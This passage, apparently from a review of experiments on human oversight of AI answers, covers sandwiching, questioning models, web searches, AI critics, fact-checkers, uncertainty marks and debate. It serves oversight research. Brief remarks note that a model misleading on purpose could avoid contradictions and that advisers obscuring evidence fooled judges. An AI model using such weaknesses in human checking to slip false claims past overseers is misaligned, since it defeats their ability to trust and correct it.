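Specialists need time to look for a contradiction, but the effect of time alone is uncertain because none of these studies varied how long the same people had. Time alone was clearly not enough for the *BMJ* reviewers. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports a training trial in which untrained reviewers spent an average of 109 minutes on a paper and trained reviewers 117. By contrast, the emergency department physicians took a median of 32 seconds per AI-assisted note, and the fastest of the radiologists needed about 25 seconds per report.

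These differences make sense given the checkers' tasks. An emergency physician who has just treated the same case can spot an invented splint at a glance. A reviewer who has to work out from several pages of methods whether a trial was fair may lose patience before finding all the flaws. An overseer with no record to compare against has to find the evidence first, so they will need more time per claim than either.

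Training experts to look for errors helped only a little. Schroter and colleagues gave some reviewers face-to-face training and others a self-study package. Both groups found significantly more of the major errors than untrained reviewers did, but the benefit had disappeared six months later, according to ReimagineReview, a website on experiments with peer review. The trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection, so they may simply have become more willing to object.

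Later trials have found much the same. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, examined ten studies of training for peer reviewers and concluded that it may slightly improve their ability to detect errors. Emails reminding reviewers to use a checklist probably did little or nothing to make the papers' reporting more complete. The benefits of a short course for AI raters might fade just as quickly, unless the raters keep practising on texts with known errors.

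### Expecting an error

People who expect errors find more of them. *Memory and the Moses illusion* varied how many of its questions contained a false name or detail. Participants caught a larger share of these errors when more questions contained one, but they still missed many.

The physicians who edited replies to patients may also have done so much worse than the doctors who checked clinical notes partly because they expected fewer errors. About half of the notes contained an error, and the doctors' only task was to find it. Only four of the 18 drafted replies contained one, and the physicians were trying to answer a patient. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. In a survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe to use.

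Signal detection theory gives an idea of how large such an effect would have to be. If the physicians had the same sensitivity as Doctor 2 and differed only in their criterion, they would have had to raise it by about one standard deviation to catch a third of the errors instead of 71%. In the visual search experiments described earlier, a shift that large appeared only when targets were as rare as one in a hundred images. Errors appeared in 22% of the drafts, which seems too often for rarity alone to produce such a shift. The physicians' trust in the AI, their focus on the reply and the nature of the errors probably contributed as well.

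*Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues tested the effect of trust more directly. They had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms for signs of cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

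| Experience | Mammograms rated correctly, suggestion right | Mammograms rated correctly, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups scored almost equally well when the suggestions were right, perhaps because the less experienced radiologists could follow them. The wrong suggestions revealed a large difference in how well the groups could rate mammograms without that help. A developer who tested overseers only on correct output would have missed almost all of this difference. But even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating to more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion, although they were working in their own field and could see the image.

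## Experiments where non-experts may question the model or search the web

Most of the readers and specialists described so far could use only the text and their own knowledge. In practice, a person who doubts an AI answer can look the claim up or ask the model to explain it. Neither requires specialist training, so either might make up for some of what a non-expert doesn't know.

### Sandwiching

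Researchers can test a method of checking a model's answers only if someone can tell whether those answers are right. Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *the case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed a design, now called sandwiching, that meets this condition. Researchers choose a task on which the model knows more than the non-expert participants but less than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and researchers then use experts or an answer key to judge how well they did.

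In Cotra's example, people without medical training would try to get only sound medical advice from a language model, without consulting a doctor or the medical literature, and doctors would then grade the result. Experts take no part until the grading because the experiment is practice for supervising systems that know more than any expert.

Bowman and colleagues ran the first substantial test in 2022, using a chatbot from Anthropic. One group answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions from high-school to professional level. Another group answered questions about short stories of about 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit that left too little time to read the story. Each participant answered 100 questions with the chatbot and 100 without it.

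| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model, with the best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts, or readers without a time limit (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People and the model did better together than either did alone. In their notes, participants described sensible ways of questioning the model. Some asked for specific facts and definitions before the main question, so that a wrong answer would not mislead them. Others presented each option as a separate true-or-false question in a fresh conversation and looked for inconsistencies. With the stories, they asked for quotations they could find in the text.

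Bowman and colleagues found this encouraging but did not think the method good enough for high-stakes use. They had shown participants the correct answer after every question, which helped them learn what worked, and real overseers rarely get such feedback. The results also come from only four people per task, because the researchers excluded one person from each group who had scored far above the others without the model. Participants were also overconfident, and when their combined vote on an exam question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

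### Did the questioning help?

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) re-examined the transcripts of that experiment. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they were right and 5.6 when they were wrong, and they did best when they sent none. The gap was wider in a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model, at 3.6 messages against 5.8 (extended version of Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025). The story questions showed no such pattern.

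Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may simply have answered the exam questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. If a person knows a share k of the answers, and the model is right on a share m of the others, this strategy scores

k + (1 − k)m

The published scores allow a rough test of the formula. If people working alone guess among the four options whenever they don't know the answer, a score of 57.2% means they know about 43% of the answers. The model also scored 57.2%, and with m set to that value the formula predicts 75.6%. The participants scored 75.4%. For the stories, the formula predicts 72%, but participants scored 77%, perhaps because they could check the model's quotations against the text.

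Questioning the model may still have helped on the exam questions, despite the close match. The model was probably less accurate on questions that people couldn't answer. If so, the simple strategy would have scored lower, and questioning must have made up the difference. People may also have sent more messages because a question was hard, which would explain why long conversations more often ended in a wrong answer.

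But the result is much less encouraging for oversight if the strategy explains most of it. Someone who follows the strategy catches the model's errors only on questions they could have answered themselves, so a non-expert who knows none of the answers gains nothing over the model alone. In general, the gain is k(1 − m), which is about 18 percentage points in the exam example but only 2 if the model is right 95% of the time.

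### Questioning a model that is right three times in four

Recchia and colleagues then tested people who knew little about the subjects in question. They gave 192 online participants four questions each, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. GPT-3.5 had answered exactly three of each participant's four questions correctly beforehand.

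Participants first gave a probability for each answer, then questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked and gave a final probability. They typically spent about seven minutes per question. The instructions said the model was usually but not always right, and included the tips from the earlier experiment. Participants could not use the web.

Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, a large improvement, but the model's own answers were right 75% of the time, so people would have done better to copy them. Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, which found a similar pattern. When an AI system was better than people at a task, people working with it usually did worse than the system alone.

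The shortfall came from rejecting correct answers. The model was wrong on 192 of the 768 questions, one per participant, and participants answered 72 of those (38%) correctly. The overall score implies that they were right on about 82% of the 576 questions the model had answered correctly. They corrected 72 of the model's errors but got about 103 questions wrong that the model had got right.

If failing to side with a correct answer counts as a false alarm, the hit rate is 38%, the false-alarm rate is 18% and d′ is about 0.6. Lay readers who couldn't ask questions had a d′ of about 0.7 for subtle errors in everyday answers. The legal and medical questions were much harder, so questioning the model may still have helped. But the 38% hit rate is below the 50% that a coin toss would have achieved on the questions the model got wrong.

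The probabilities people gave also show that they could partly tell right answers from wrong ones, but still tended to become more confident in the wrong ones. On average, the conversation multiplied the odds they gave to the model's original answer by about 4.5 when that answer was right and by 2.2 when it was wrong. Someone who began at 50% would move to 82% in the first case and 69% in the second.

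Half of the participants first read two arguments written by the model, one for each option. These participants moved less towards the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong, and were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but this difference could be due to chance. The researchers had not planned to analyse the model's wrong answers separately, so the benefit on those questions needs further testing.

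### How people caught wrong answers

The researchers read all 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer although the model had originally been wrong.

| What happened | Conversations |
|---|---|
| The participant found a contradiction, pieced together the answer from several replies, or both | 40 |
| The model supported the right answer this time | 20 |
| The participant learned nothing useful | 6 |
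| The participant apparently entered the opposite of what they meant | 4 |
| The participant already knew the answer | 1 |
| The participant broke the rules and used an outside source | 1 |

People therefore succeeded through skilful questioning on at most 40 (21%) of the model's 192 wrong answers. In the 20 cases where the model supported the right answer, they only had to believe the model.

Looking for contradictions between a model's replies can expose a guess, but it is much less likely to expose a mistake that the model makes consistently. Suppose a model picks the wrong one of two answers 60% of the time. If a person asks the same question in three fresh conversations, there is a 72% chance that the replies will disagree. If the model picks the wrong answer 95% of the time, the chance is only 14%.

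Recchia and colleagues also tested whether another copy of GPT-3.5 could learn from the participants. They gave it one of each person's conversations and told it to imitate the questioning on 72 new questions. Imitating one participant, who had questioned the model at unusual length, raised accuracy the most, from 75% to 84.9%. The researchers think that the long exchanges mainly gave the model more chances to reconsider. That would help a model correct its own mistakes but wouldn't give the person a new way to recognise them.

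A model that misleads on purpose could avoid obvious contradictions. In 2023 experiments by Michael and colleagues, a judge could question a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the judges' mistakes to human advisers obscuring the relevant evidence. When Khan and colleagues used language models as advisers in 2024, judges agreed more often with the stronger ones and became less accurate as a result.

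### Searching the web

In their second study, Recchia and colleagues gave participants more time, better pay and access to outside sources. They hired 106 freelancers in the UK to answer 48 questions each on the same two areas of law, surgery and translation into Lojban. Participants gave an initial probability, read a long answer by GPT-4 and gave a second probability. They then searched the web for about 20 minutes, without AI tools, and gave a final probability. GPT-4 was again right on 75% of the questions, and participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

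People became more confident in GPT-4's answer after searching, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. Automation bias could first have led people to trust the machine's answer, and confirmation bias could then have shaped their searches. One participant became more confident in a wrong medical answer after finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

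Finding nothing against an answer is a reason to trust it a little more, but only if the search would probably have exposed a mistake. Suppose that 75% of answers are right and that a search turns up contrary evidence for 30% of wrong answers and for none of the right ones. A person who finds nothing should raise their confidence from 75% to 81%, and a person who finds contrary evidence should lower it to zero. Average confidence in wrong answers should therefore fall from 75% to about 57%. The freelancers' confidence in wrong answers rose on average, which suggests that they gave too much weight to what they found.

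GPT-4 was wrong on only 12 of the 48 questions, so a few topics with misleading search results could have had a large effect. Participants' confidence rose more when GPT-4 was right, so they did distinguish somewhat between right and wrong answers.

Half of the freelancers also received a list of research questions written by GPT-4, but it did not help them. They answered 73% of the test questions correctly, compared with 74% for the others, and neither group beat GPT-4. For the test questions GPT-4 had got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Participants in the second wave could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer, but their confidence in wrong answers still rose.

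Ten other people answered the questions by searching the web without seeing an AI answer. They averaged 73%, about the same as the people who saw GPT-4's answers. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main study, while two others scored 50% and 58%. This spread suggests that some non-experts are much better at research than others, and that reading the same AI answers may make their verdicts more alike. However, ten people are too few to show that the AI answers lowered the best researchers' scores.

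Searching can also mislead people when no AI is involved. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments, reported in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*. In the first, they asked some of about 3,000 Americans to search online before judging recent news articles. This made people 19% more likely to rate a false article as true. In a second experiment, people judged an article before and after searching. Of those who first rated a false article as false, 17.6% rated it true after searching. Only 5.8% of those who first rated it true switched to false.

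The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality sources. An article's distinctive wording can lead readers to other sites that repeat the same story. The same could happen with a false claim in an AI answer if the model learned it from a popular myth or an unreliable website. If the model invented the claim, there may be no page that supports or contradicts it. A reader who treats the lack of contradiction as support will still be misled.

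Searching the web sometimes helps. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated false videos less credible after looking for information online, and their average score for content fell from 2.2 to 1.9. They already doubted the videos, so confirmation bias would have pushed them towards the truth. The topic alone doesn't explain the result, because Aslett and colleagues found that searching increased belief in false articles about COVID-19.

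### Questions that searching cannot easily settle

Some questions are too hard for even capable people with plenty of time to search. Rein and colleagues had specialists write GPQA, a set of 448 biology, physics and chemistry questions meant to be hard to answer with a search engine. Highly skilled people from outside the relevant field spent an average of more than 30 minutes on each question with unrestricted web access. They were right 34% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four options, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). Someone who could answer 12% of the questions and guessed the rest would get the same score. Experts scored 65%, or 74% after discounting questions they later recognised as flawed.

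These people had to find the answer themselves, which can be harder than checking one that a model has explained. The questions are also deliberately difficult, so the result is weak evidence about claims that one search can settle, such as who took the first picture of an exoplanet. But it shows that time, intelligence and web access can't always replace training in a field. An overseer may need that training to know what to search for and to understand what they find.

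*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared online raters with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. On the hardest GPQA questions, individual raters were right 38% of the time and the model 68%. Across a wider range of tasks, a majority of raters was right and the model wrong on 8.9% of items, or about 29% of the model's errors.

A developer who looked for those errors by having people answer first and then checking where they disagreed with the model would often find the raters' mistakes instead. The majority of raters scored 50% overall and the model scored 69%, which implies that the model was right and the raters wrong on about 28% of items. When only one of them was right, it was the model about three times out of four.

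### When people stop saying "I don't know"

An overseer who can't judge an answer can still help by saying so, because a developer can then send the answer to a specialist or leave it out of the training data. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) found in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* that people rarely say they don't know when an AI answer is available.

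In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always decline to answer, and some could also consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose questions that this model would almost always get wrong. In Study 4, the model's answers appeared automatically.

In three of the studies, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, while "I don't know" cost nothing.

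| Study | Payment per answer | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | None | 36% | 6% | Not measured | Not measured |
| 1b | None | 44% | 3% | Not measured | Not measured |
| 2 | None | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | 10 cents | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | None | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | 10 cents | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
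| 4 | None | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | 10 cents | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The advice led people to give wrong answers instead of saying "I don't know". People with AI also gave fewer right answers, so some must have accepted a wrong suggestion on questions they would otherwise have got right. They were also more confident. In Study 2, without payment, average confidence was 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without it.

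Payment made people more careful. In Study 3, paid participants asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and those with AI gave more right answers. But those with AI still declined to answer only 8% of the time, compared with 41% for paid participants without it. At those rates, a paid participant with AI lost an average of 6 cents per question and would have done better to say "I don't know" every time.

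Marcoccia and colleagues designed the experiments so that the AI almost always failed, so the results don't show how often AI advice misleads people in ordinary use. Someone used to a reliable chatbot has good reason to accept its answer, and the experiments did not test whether people are equally unwilling to say "I don't know" when the advice is usually right. The participants were also answering questions, whereas an overseer is explicitly asked to judge the AI's answer.

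Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton business school varied the accuracy of an AI assistant without telling participants. Orland reports in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* that the 1,372 participants accepted the assistant's faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time. Marcoccia and colleagues add that people who consulted the assistant when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident, and that paying them for accuracy did not eliminate the problem.

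## Experiments where another AI helps with the check

When people check a model's answers, the figure that matters most for a single false claim is the correction rate, the share of the model's wrong answers on which the human judgement is right. Overall accuracy can hide it. Suppose the model is right on a share a of the questions, and people are right on a share q₁ of those and a share q₀ of the rest. Then

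overall accuracy = a·q₁ + (1 − a)·q₀

and q₀ is the correction rate. Help from another AI can raise q₁ and lower q₀ at the same time. In this invented example, a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right.

| | People right where the model is right | People right where the model is wrong | Overall accuracy | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without help | 64 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 74% | 50% |
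| With help | 70 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 74% | 20% |

The help made no difference to overall accuracy, but people now miss 16 of the model's errors instead of 10. Overall accuracy is less sensitive to missed errors when the model is better. If a model is right 98% of the time, the same fall in the correction rate lowers overall accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points.

### Candidate answers and subtasks

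In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in 35,613 judgements by 416 people recruited through Prolific. The 3,957 questions covered facts, reasoning, cultural knowledge and whether an AI system had behaved safely or honestly. The researchers chose material that a screening model got right less than 70% of the time, so wrong answers were far more common than in ordinary use. Three people answered each question under each condition, and their most common answer counted as the committee's.

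Some raters picked one of up to three candidate answers written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a short rationale. The researchers shuffled the candidates and hid the model's confidence, because people tend to accept whatever a model ranks first.

For other raters, Gemini 3 Flash split the question into subtasks and answered each one several times. When its answers to a subtask mostly agreed, it filled in the result for the rater to edit. It left the other subtasks blank for the rater to answer. It then either split the unresolved parts further or combined everything into a final response for the rater to review.

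| Committee | Overall accuracy | Accuracy where the model was right | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | About 76% | 36.7% |
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | About 84% | 20.6% |
| No help, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | About 78% | 36.2% |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 64.5% | About 89% | 21.8% |

Sonnet got about 1,370 questions wrong. Committees without help answered roughly 500 of these correctly, while committees that saw Sonnet's candidate answers got only about 280 right. With subtasks, overall accuracy rose by two points, but the correction rate fell by 14 points.

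The candidate answers often included the right one, but raters usually did not choose it. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong and another candidate was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one 11% of the time on questions about whether a chatbot's message was deceptive, and 16% of the time on questions about which of two replies a user had preferred. Picking at random would have succeeded at least a third of the time. The raters could not see which candidate was Sonnet's top answer, so they probably found its rationale for the wrong answer more convincing.

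Subtasks failed for a different reason. On the cultural questions, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks and left none blank in 86.5% of sessions. The raters were supposed to supply information the model lacked, but they mostly reviewed what it had written.

The largest loss came on 300 factual questions chosen to require a web search, where candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points. Without help, committees got about 80% of these questions right. The models could search the web when the researchers tested them on the questions, but not when they helped raters, so raters saw suggestions that Sonnet had produced from memory.

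One of these questions asked for a Danish film director born exactly 24 years after a Danish singer-songwriter and 60 years after a Danish film producer. One of the three unaided raters found the answer, Nicolas Winding Refn. The three raters with subtasks each started from a different fact that Gemini had filled in, and each arrived at a different wrong director. Gemini's own final answer was right, but raters given this kind of help did not see it.

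Elsewhere, both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on 120 questions, drawn from legislation and medical sources, about differences between groups of people. On detailed plans for a household robot, help seemed to make committees more willing to approve plans rather than better at telling safe ones from unsafe ones. Committees rejected 89.7% of the unsafe plans without help, 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtasks, and those with help also judged more of the safe plans correctly.

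Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational. They ran the conditions as separate studies and cannot show that they assigned people at random, so the groups may have differed in skill. They also tested each kind of help with only one model, so they cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the model. Small differences in overall accuracy are especially unreliable. Before the final analysis, the researchers fixed a program for reading raters' answers that had been discarding a quarter of the unaided responses to the cultural questions. This error had produced most of the apparent benefit of subtasks on those questions. Such problems are less likely to account for the fall of about 15 points in the correction rate, which occurred with both models.

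### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues found a form of help that did not lower the correction rate. They built an AI fact-checker that split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It ran up to 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of runs that agreed with the most common verdict. For the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the researchers varied how much of its work raters could see.

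Raters who saw only the search results and quotations scored higher than unaided raters when the fact-checker's hidden verdict was right (79.3% against 71.3%). When the verdict was wrong, they scored 64.0% against 61.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Raters who also saw the reasoning and the verdicts scored 84–86% when the fact-checker was right. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help, despite warnings in several places that the information could be misleading. The gain and the loss roughly cancelled out.

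The evidence may have done no harm because a fact-checker can quote its sources accurately and still reach a wrong verdict. Raters who see the quotations without the fact-checker's mistaken reasoning can still draw the right conclusion. Hiding the verdict would presumably have helped much less if the search had returned only pages that repeat a popular myth. The experiment also covered only sentences on which the fact-checker was unsure. Nobody has shown that evidence alone protects people when an AI is confidently wrong, and Shi and colleagues recommend testing that next.

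The benefit disappeared as the raters gained practice. In a later round with the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence alone no longer made a significant difference on the uncertain sentences, and showing everything, including verdicts and confidence, lowered accuracy. A developer who tests an assistant on new raters could therefore keep using it after it has started to make raters less accurate.

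Help that doesn't recommend an answer also did well in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), an experiment on reporting illegal online content under EU law. When the AI was wrong, the odds of choosing the correct legal provision were about eleven times higher (plausible range 4 to 28) with "evaluative" help, designed to help people weigh the options themselves, than with conventional explanations. People did worst when the AI's suggestion was wrong but close to correct, and much better when it was out of scope. Similarly, in the Moses illusion, people overlook a wrong name more often when it is closely related to the right one.

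Direct recommendations from an AI can sometimes improve human review. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers checked whether cases met the requirements for a default judgment, a court ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. Reviewers working alone did worse than the AI on every requirement, but reviewers with its help generally did better than either alone. They sometimes followed a wrong recommendation, but they caught most of the AI's mistakes and gained more from its correct advice than they lost from its errors. This kind of help may work well for legal requirements because reviewers can check each recommendation against the case documents.

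Showing people candidate answers also did less harm in an earlier test. Xu and colleagues showed people a model's two best answers to questions it was unsure about. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, although the smaller gain could be due to chance. Participants still adopted the wrong answers more often than not.

Having people commit to a judgement before they see the AI's may also help. The teaching experts in the study by Dong and colleagues scored each video first. After seeing a score the researchers had altered, they revised 21% of their own ratings, and the researchers counted only 17% of those revisions as misdirected. No comparison group saw the AI's scores first, so something other than the order may have protected them.

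### Critics and AI fact-checks

An AI critic points out suspected errors in another model's work, which could spare a non-expert from finding them. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) inserted bugs into computer code and compared written reviews by models with those by contractors of the kind OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. The contractors spent a median of 50 minutes on a task, but ordinary ChatGPT and a specially trained version, CriticGPT, both caught many more of the bugs. The contractors had Python experience, but some tasks required subject knowledge they lacked, which made them non-experts on those tasks.

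People who worked with CriticGPT did better than people alone, but according to Shi and colleagues, the combination did not beat the model alone. More thorough critics catch more real problems, but Jain and colleagues mention that in the CriticGPT work they also invent more. Someone still has to decide which objections are real.

Newer critics also miss many errors. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 produced code and analyses with planted errors, and other models, including Gemini and GPT-5.4, reviewed them. Even the combined reviews of two models matched only 56.7% of the planted errors, though the program that compared the reviews with the list of errors may have missed some valid matches. A person who checks only what the critics flag will miss the remaining errors. If that person confirms 80% of the real errors among the flags, they will catch about 45% of all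 the errors.

Readers may not benefit even when an AI fact-checker catches most false claims. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them false. Some participants also saw fact-checks by GPT-3.5, which identified 18 of the 20 false headlines as false and was unsure about the other two.

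| Headline | Called true | Unsure | Called false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false | 0 | 2 | 18 |

Participants who had to see the AI's fact-checks were no better than the control group at telling true headlines from false ones. The gap between the shares of true and false headlines they believed was 4.5 percentage points smaller than in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. Fact-checks written by people widened the gap by 18 points, mostly by raising belief in true headlines.

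The AI's mistakes had clearer effects than its successes. Belief in the four true headlines that it called false fell by almost 13 points, and belief in the two false headlines that it was unsure about rose by 9. Someone who believed every headline except those the AI called false would still have been right about 34 of the 40, but participants had no way of knowing that "unsure" usually meant the headline was true.

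In another group, participants could choose whether to see each fact-check. They were more likely to believe false headlines when they looked at the fact-check, even if it correctly labeled the headline false. Because participants chose which fact-checks to see, this does not show that the fact-checks caused the belief. GPT-3.5 also had no information about recent news, and a current model with web access would presumably give uncertain answers much less often.

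### Marking the uncertain parts

If a model could mark the least certain parts of its answer, readers would know where to look for a false claim. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested this in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* with 192 people who had degrees but no medical job. Each person answered eight difficult medical questions with the help of prepared answers from GPT-4o-mini, four of which were wrong. For each question, they chose between two options and could follow links or search the web first.

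One group saw no uncertainty marks, and a second saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram with a score for the main claim and for each supporting or opposing argument. A fourth saw the answer with its uncertain words shaded red. The shading was based on the probability the model assigned to each word as it wrote, and the scores came from asking the model how uncertain it was.

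| Uncertainty shown for | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82% | 53% |
| The whole answer | 77% | 44% |
| Each reasoning step | 82% | 49% |
| Each word | 88% | 42% |

Because there are only two options, the last column is the correction rate, and a coin toss would score 50%. None of the marks raised the correction rate. The apparent falls could be due to chance, because the effect of the AI being right or wrong did not differ significantly between the groups. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly either.

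The marks did change how people worked. Shading individual words made people agree with the AI in 73% of cases, up from 67% without marks. Scores for each reasoning step led people to check less. They clicked links for 32% of questions instead of 56%, and searched the web for 25% instead of 34%. Some seem to have used the diagram instead of checking.

Word probabilities are a poor guide to false claims because they measure how predictable a word is, not whether the statement is true. A model may be unsure which of two synonyms to use in a true sentence, and almost certain of the wrong name in a false one. The shading would then draw attention to the true sentence and make the false one look safe. Villavicencio and colleagues chose not to select answers with good uncertainty estimates, since current models are often overconfident when they are wrong. Better estimates might give better results.

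### Debate between models

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. Researchers hope that a non-expert who could not find a false claim will recognise it once an opponent points it out. They usually compare debate with a single adviser that argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports one of the better results. People judged claims about COVID-19 before and after hearing either an AI debate or a single AI adviser. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate but barely changed with a single adviser (61.4% to 60.0%). The benefit was greatest for people whose beliefs about COVID-19 were already mainstream.

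In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that chance could easily explain. The debate group started ten points lower, so some of its improvement may be a recovery from an unlucky start. On related subtopics, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which was not a statistically significant increase.

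Jain and colleagues tested debate by giving raters two reports from the AI fact-checker, one arguing that a sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. The raters were about as accurate as they were without help, whether the fact-checker's own verdict was right or wrong. They may have ignored the reports. A single exchange also gives neither side a chance to answer the other. Jain and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which debate helped only when the debaters knew something the judge did not, but raters who can search the web have access to much of the same evidence as the debaters.

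The usual comparison is between debate and a single adviser who defends the wrong answer half the time, which makes debate look better than it might in practice. A chatbot normally gives the answer it rates most likely, so it is wrong much less often than that. Recchia and colleagues describe a fairer comparison by Kenton and colleagues, in which the adviser chooses which answer to defend. But Kenton and colleagues used weak language models as judges, so their results do not show how well people would judge.

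Mathematical proofs also show that certain forms of debate can catch a dishonest system with only a few human judgements. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that these proofs treat the human judgements as correct by definition. That assumption fails when a non-expert misjudges the step that decides the debate. The paper instead assumes limits on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person does the check wrongly. Someone would have to measure both rates for each use.

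Debate may also become less effective as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in strength between the overseer and the system, but success fell in all four games as the system grew stronger.

### Could an AI do the check alone?

On average, an AI can already check facts better than a non-expert. The fact-checker built by Jain and colleagues judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual raters and 80.6% for a majority of raters. But an average like this can hide a checker's strong tendency to flag or to accept sentences.

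Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, exposed such tendencies by testing models on pairs of clinical notes that differ by one sentence, with an error in only one of the two. The model sees each note separately and succeeds on a pair only if it flags the note with the error and passes the other, so guessing by coin toss would succeed 25% of the time.

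Of 15 freely downloadable models, 13 averaged below 25% across tests in English, Chinese and Japanese. The best, Qwen 3-32B, scored 28%. The weakest, Gemma 3-4B, flagged 94% of the flawed notes but also 93% of the sound ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.1. Yet on one English test it ranked in the top three by F1, a common score that ignores correctly passed sound notes. If half the notes are flawed, a program that flags every note gets an F1 of 0.67.

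Many of the models could find the right sentence to check but couldn't tell whether it was false. When a model flagged both notes in a pair on that English test, it had usually cited the false sentence in the flawed note (69% of the time on average, compared with 13% for a random pick). In 38% of these pairs, it also cited the corresponding sentence in the sound note as an error. Such a model might still help a doctor decide which sentence to examine, but a non-expert would have no way to tell whether that sentence was false.

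OpenAI's GPT-5 mini did better on the same test, succeeding on 42.3% of pairs. Multiplying the share of flawed notes it flagged by the share of sound notes it passed gives about 47%. The same calculation for the two doctors who checked similar notes gives about 63% and 51%. The comparison is rough because the doctors' test also included real hospital notes. Zhang and Beheshti tested none of the leading models of 2026, and their results mainly concern models that a hospital could run on its own computers.

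The AI overseers that Chen and colleagues tested also over-flagged. They rejected more correct restaurant recommendations when these came with more detailed accounts of how they had been checked. The evidence was customer reviews. Across the five models, the average false-alarm rate rose from 39% to 60%. It rose less for two Claude Opus models, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%.

The overseer's stated reason for about 60% of the wrong rejections was that it was unclear which restaurant a review described. Adding the restaurant's name to each review eliminated rejections for this reason and greatly reduced the false alarms. But three of the five models still rejected more correct recommendations when the accounts were longer. The model that did so most often had an average confidence of 94 out of 100 when it was wrong, no lower than when it was right, so a developer could not use confidence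 to filter out its false alarms.

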